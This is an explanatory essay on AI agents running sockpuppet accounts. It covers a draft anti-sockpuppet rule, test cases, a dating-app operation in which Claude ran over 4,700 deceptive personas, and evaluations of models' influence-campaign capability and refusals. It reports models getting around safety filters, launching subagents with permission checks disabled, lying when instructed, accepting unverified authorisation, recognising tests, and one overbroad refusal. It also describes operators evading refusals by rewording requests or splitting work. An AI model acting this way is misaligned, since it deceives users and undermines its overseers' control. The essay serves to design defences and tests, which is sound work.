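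Her case still differs from the shopkeeper's. Nobody would have mistaken the signature on one leaflet for several independent residents, and Ohio's law required authors to give their names. A rule against hidden common control could let the shopkeeper stay anonymous and require only that his objections count as one. That would be much less intrusive, though the Court has not decided whether such a rule would be constitutional.

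Lying is not automatically unlawful either. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military medals, but distinguished such lies from those told to obtain money or other benefits. That distinction helps explain why a rule on fake product reviews is easier to defend than one on fake political opinions. The shopkeeper's case falls between the two because his personas express a political view that also protects his income.

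The First Amendment restrains governments, not private websites. In *Moody*, the majority also treated platforms' decisions about what to publish as protected speech. Reddit or Wikipedia can therefore ban sockpuppets that an American legislature might have to tolerate. A public council has less freedom to ban them from its own comment page.

A rule that never asks for a name could still endanger a woman hiding from a violent former partner if enforcing it linked her two accounts. A law could protect her by copying Wikipedia's exception, which lets a person keep a second account private if the two accounts stay out of the same discussions.

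## Writing and testing a rule for AI agents

Most of the laws and policies above apply only once the accounts exist, and few of them mention common control. A rule for the agent itself could keep it from opening the second account at all. This draft could go into a model's training, an agent program's settings or a website's terms:

*These rules cover everything an agent does, including through its other sessions and any agents it directs. Whoever set the task answers for the accounts it opens.*

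1. An agent does not present accounts under common control as independent of each other.
2. It does not open or use an extra account to escape a ban, or to get more than one share of anything a site limits per person or customer.
3. Where a site permits one operator several accounts in the same setting, each account carries a visible link to that operator, who may use a pseudonym.
4. When someone sincerely asks, the agent answers truthfully whether it is an AI and whether its operator runs other accounts in the discussion. If it does not know, it says so.
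5. Researchers may depart from these rules with the participants' consent, and safety testers may do so on closed systems. Both must first record the exception in a log that someone outside the project can inspect.

### Reasons for the wording

The opening lines are there because agents increasingly work in teams. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are agents working under its direction. If the shopkeeper's agent gave each of forty subagents one account, no subagent would have a second account to declare. The opening lines also make the person who set a task responsible for any accounts the agent opens on its own initiative. The agent can't pay a fine, so if the person weren't responsible either, people could avoid responsibility by leaving their agents unattended.

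The ban on extra accounts applies even if the site treated the user unfairly, because an agent usually has only the user's side of the story and the user can still appeal or open another account themselves. A real drawback of the rule is that a dissident banned by a hostile platform would lose the agent's help.

The duty to answer truthfully has no exception for small lies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to state falsehoods when instructed to, if it judged them fairly harmless. One persona claiming to be human in a thread about a car park could easily seem harmless.

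Mythos 5.1 was also somewhat more willing than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. An agent therefore shouldn't waive the rule just because a user claims to be a researcher. Instead, the software around it should check for a log entry. The Zurich team could not have used this exception, because the forum's members had not consented.

### Four test cases

The electricity supplier with forty regional help accounts complies if each account shows the supplier's name. The case is harder when an employee takes over a chat but sends replies that the AI drafted. If the customer then asks "Am I talking to a person?", a truthful answer has to mention both the employee and the AI.

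A novelist can ask an AI agent to write forty angry letters from her characters to a fictional council, because the rule applies to accounts and characters in a manuscript don't have any. If she opens accounts for the characters to promote the book, their profiles must make the link to her clear, and the accounts can't pose as readers who loved it.

Models already make similar distinctions, though they don't always draw the line in the same place. When a user asked for a novel scene with a deceptive phone call about polling places, Mythos 5.1 engaged with the scene but left out the caller's script, which would have worked equally well in a real call. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model declining to write tweets in which fictional personas reacted to a debate, because the tweets could serve as templates for fake grassroots support. That refusal seems too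 broad, since a satirist might want the same tweets. The model can't tell from the text alone whether someone will post the tweets from separate accounts, but the software that holds the accounts can detect this.

A hospital employee might have an agent publish evidence of falsified records under a pseudonym while she keeps her ordinary account. Requiring every account to link to its operator would expose her, so the rule requires the link only within one setting and lets it point to a pseudonym. Her agent would admit to being an AI if asked, but wouldn't have to say whom it works for. She would need to keep her ordinary account out of that discussion. She also couldn't publish the evidence from three accounts posing as three nurses, because readers would take them for separate witnesses.

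Labelling accounts doesn't correct a vote count, so the shopkeeper's agent may vote only once, even if it holds forty labelled accounts. But if forty residents each tell the same assistant how to vote, they are forty operators, and the assistant may cast all forty votes, provided the council accepts votes from agents.

### The dating apps

Training the model to follow the rule carries over to every product built on the model, but a case in Anthropic's September 2026 report shows why that isn't enough. A studio in China built more than 20 dating apps, advertised them as fully human, and sold users coins to keep chatting. During two weeks in April, Claude ran more than 4,700 personas on the apps, which talked to at least 25,000 people. The personas accounted for about 2.36 million messages, or about two every second. Each persona accounted for only about 36 a day, which wouldn't look odd for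 a keen dater.

About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to hold video calls and follow users on social media. A user who doubted one match could therefore get convincing proof that another was real. A different company's model suggested replies for these workers, and a third model edited pictures.

In each exchange, Claude had only one user's messages and instructions that resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. It had no information about the advertising, the coins or the thousands of other personas. The same instructions might have been harmless on an app whose users knew they were chatting with invented characters.

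Claude had some warning signs. Its instructions were never to disclose that it was automated and to deflect requests for video calls. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, including when users mentioned serious illness or distress, but stayed in character in its replies. Better training might have helped with this. The studio's software kept track of users who suspected a bot, so some had presumably asked whether they were talking to one. But answering them all truthfully would still not have revealed to Claude that one studio ran 4,700 personas.

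### Registers, logs and operator identifiers

The agent software, which stores an agent's logins and memory between sessions, can supply some of the missing information by keeping a register of accounts. Suppose the shopkeeper asks his agent for the nurse's account on Monday and the father's on Tuesday, in separate conversations. Each request looks like one resident wanting help. But on Tuesday the register would already list the nurse's account for the same planning page, so the software could refuse the second account without the model judging his intentions.

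| Where the rule is applied | What it can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model's training | Requests and answers in one conversation | Each part of a forbidden task may look ordinary |
| Agent software | All accounts the program holds | The operator may control the software |
| Receiving platform | All accounts on its own site | It may not know which accounts belong together |

The receiving platform can set limits without the operator's cooperation, and it sees every account, whichever model runs it. If agents carry identifiers that reliably point to their operators, the platform can count all of an operator's accounts as one.

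The studio behind the dating apps controlled both the agent software and the platform, so neither would have helped in that case. Apple's and Google's app stores reviewed the apps, but the studio had designed its apps to behave differently during review and to look unrelated to each other.

Anthropic could still compare conversations across sessions, where thousands of personas with similar instructions stand out. But its view was incomplete, because the studio got access through resellers and many throwaway organisations, and used other AI companies' models for the workers' replies and the pictures. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the studio and shared its findings with the other AI companies.

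### The cost to privacy

A register doesn't need to contain messages, so it is less intrusive than a log of conversations. But it would still list the hospital employee's accounts, which is the information her employer would want. The software could keep the list on her own device and give each site a different tag, as a personhood credential does.

Logs are more intrusive because finding repeated instructions requires keeping what people typed. Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. That is long enough to find 4,700 personas active in the same two weeks, but probably not to connect personas that an operator creates one at a time over several years. Keeping logs longer would help detect slow campaigns, but would also expose more of other people's conversations to leaks and court orders.

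Some customers can use Anthropic's models without Anthropic retaining their data. This protects confidential work, but Anthropic found an unauthorised research platform using such an arrangement to hide its requests. Anthropic plans to offer automated monitoring of data that stays in the customer's own systems. That would reduce how much data Anthropic holds, but it might make it harder to spot one operator behind several customers.

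### Testing whether models can run a campaign

Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview introduced a test of whether a model can run an influence campaign by itself. The model received simulated social media tools and had to deal with simulated moderators and opponents. In one scenario, a user wanted a fake grassroots campaign to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting. In the other, the user wanted to inflame social and political divisions. Each scenario had 70 success criteria.

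Anthropic tested "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have less training to refuse harmful requests. Mythos Preview met 59.5% of the criteria for voter suppression and 42.1% for polarization, compared with 54.4% and 33.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview still needed substantial human direction and could not manage personas effectively by itself. The fully trained version scored close to 0% because it generally refused from the start.

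In July, Anthropic made the test harder. Models had to find phone numbers and email addresses before opening accounts, and to keep a campaign going for several simulated weeks despite bans and rate limits. In some runs, the user changed the objective halfway through. The table gives the median score out of 32 across eight runs at the highest difficulty. These scores cannot be compared with the April percentages.

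| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression | Polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

The scores for Mythos 5.1, published in September, are in the range that Anthropic associates with its higher risk tier for manipulation. A model in that tier can run a deceptive operation from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It can also exploit people's trust and change their beliefs over the long term without their noticing. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the model was near the top of the scale and its targets were simulated users.

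That caution is reasonable for persuasion but matters less here, because an agent breaks the draft rule as soon as it presents its personas as separate people, even if nobody is deceived. A score of 29.5 out of 32 suggests that the model could do most of the tasks involved in running such personas, at least against simulated defences.

### Testing whether released models refuse

The fully trained versions again refused both scenarios in July and September. The dating apps also used released Claude models, which stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. The most likely explanation for the difference is how the operators worded their requests. The test involves an open request for something Anthropic prohibits, whereas the studio's instructions resembled those of a legitimate companion app. A refusal rate of nearly 100% on open requests is therefore weak evidence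 that the models would refuse disguised ones.

A user's persistence also affects how well a model follows a rule. Mythos 5.1 responded harmlessly to 299 of 300 single prompts that broke Anthropic's election rules. In longer conversations, where simulated users gradually escalated their requests, it responded appropriately 90% of the time. One user repeatedly asked for a list of supporters with invented identities. The model kept declining, but its refusals described how someone could make such a list.

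It did worse on 112 harmful computer tasks covering surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. It refused all but 16 of them, or 86%. The test ran without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in its products.

Refusals have also been partial in real operations. Anthropic reports that Claude declined to cultivate personas on a large scale for a China-based operation against Uyghurs but helped plan a covert recruitment effort. In the Malaysian case, the operator got past some refusals by rewording the requests.

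An agent might also open an account that nobody asked for, to get around a limit that blocks its goal. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found that in rare cases the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. Very rarely, it launched subagents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored and did not involve sockpuppets, but an agent that reaches a rate limit has a similar reason to open a second account, so this is worth testing.

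### An acceptance test

A company could require an agent to pass a test on simulated websites before letting it hold real accounts. The tester should use the same model, agent software and safeguards that customers will get. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a test result for one may not hold for the other.

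The provider should also run a helpful-only version of the model as a control. If that version can't open a second account on the simulated site, the released model may have a clean record only because the task was too difficult.

Each forbidden task should have a permitted task that looks like it:

| Forbidden | Permitted |
|---|---|
| Post objections as forty invented residents | Write forty residents' letters for a novel |
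| Open a second account after reaching a limit | Ask the site for a higher limit |
| Vote three times for one person | Vote once for each of three people who gave their own instructions |
| Publish one leak as three witnesses | Publish it under one pseudonym |
| Deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks | Stay in character in a game whose players know |
| Praise a company through bots posing as customers | Answer customers through forty labelled bots |
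| Run fake accounts for a study with no log entry | Run them for a logged study with consent |

The account-limit task should not mention opening accounts. The tester would give the agent an ordinary job, such as collecting prices from a site, and let it run into the limit.

The tester should then report:

- how often the agent breaks the rule, according to the simulated site's records
- how often it refuses a permitted task
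- how often it answers truthfully about being an AI and about its operator's other accounts
- how many accounts it opens that nobody requested

The site's records are better evidence than the agent's own account of what it did. The refusal figure is essential because an agent that refused everything would never break the rule.

Eight runs are enough for a rough median score, but far too few to rule out rare violations. If an agent breaks the rule in none of eight runs, its true violation rate could still be as high as 31%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 clean runs, that upper limit falls to about 1%. Even a 1% rate may be too high if operators can keep trying, because forty independent attempts would give an operator a 33% chance of getting the agent to break the rule at least once.

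A reasonable standard might be that an agent never breaks the rule in 300 runs of each forbidden task and refuses in at most 5% of runs of the permitted tasks. A test for voting agents should probably be stricter.

The tester should repeat every forbidden task with the work split across separate sessions and across subagents. An Iranian malware developer described in the September report used free accounts in 16 single-person organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent once the developer split the work into smaller tasks across later sessions.

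When testing for sockpuppets, the model may be right to help in a single session. If forty sessions each request one objection from one resident, every request looks honest, and a model that refused them would also turn away real residents. The test should therefore measure how many accounts the whole system opens before the register or the logs stop it. The tester should publish this figure with the result for the model alone, so buyers can see how much protection they would lose by using different agent software.

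A model may behave differently if it realises that the website is simulated. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema argues that Anthropic gave little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

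Testers can make a test harder for the agent to recognise by placing forbidden tasks in the middle of long, ordinary jobs. They should also compare violation rates between runs where the agent showed signs of recognising the test and runs where it didn't. If the agent breaks the rule more often in runs without those signs, its overall score is too favourable.

### Models that nobody monitors

An operator who runs a downloadable model on their own computers can turn off the logs, remove the account register and retrain the model to stop refusing. The developer can run the acceptance test before release, but the result may not hold after someone alters the model. A helpful-only score is a better guide to what the altered model could do.

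Banning such an operator from a commercial model may come too late to stop the operation. Anthropic describes a customer, probably a consultant in Bamako, who used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished platform ran on local models, so banning him ended Claude's help with the engineering but did not shut the platform down. Someone could also use a commercial model to build a network of personas that runs on local models.

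Operators can also use a strict model for some of the work and a permissive one for the rest. The research platform that hid its requests from Anthropic sent other companies' models the prompts that Claude would refuse. A provider that trains its model well may therefore lose only the most suspicious requests to a competitor, while still helping with the parts of the operation that look ordinary.

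With downloadable models, the receiving platform has to do most of the enforcement. It can still limit votes, require credentials and look for accounts that behave alike. Companies that host these models for customers could also keep account registers, but an operator with enough computers can run the models without a hosting company.

The rule should therefore apply to the operator as well as the agent. If the council included the rule in the terms of its planning page, the shopkeeper would break it by presenting forty accounts as forty residents, even if he had removed every safeguard from his software. The council could then count his objections as one without identifying the model that wrote them.
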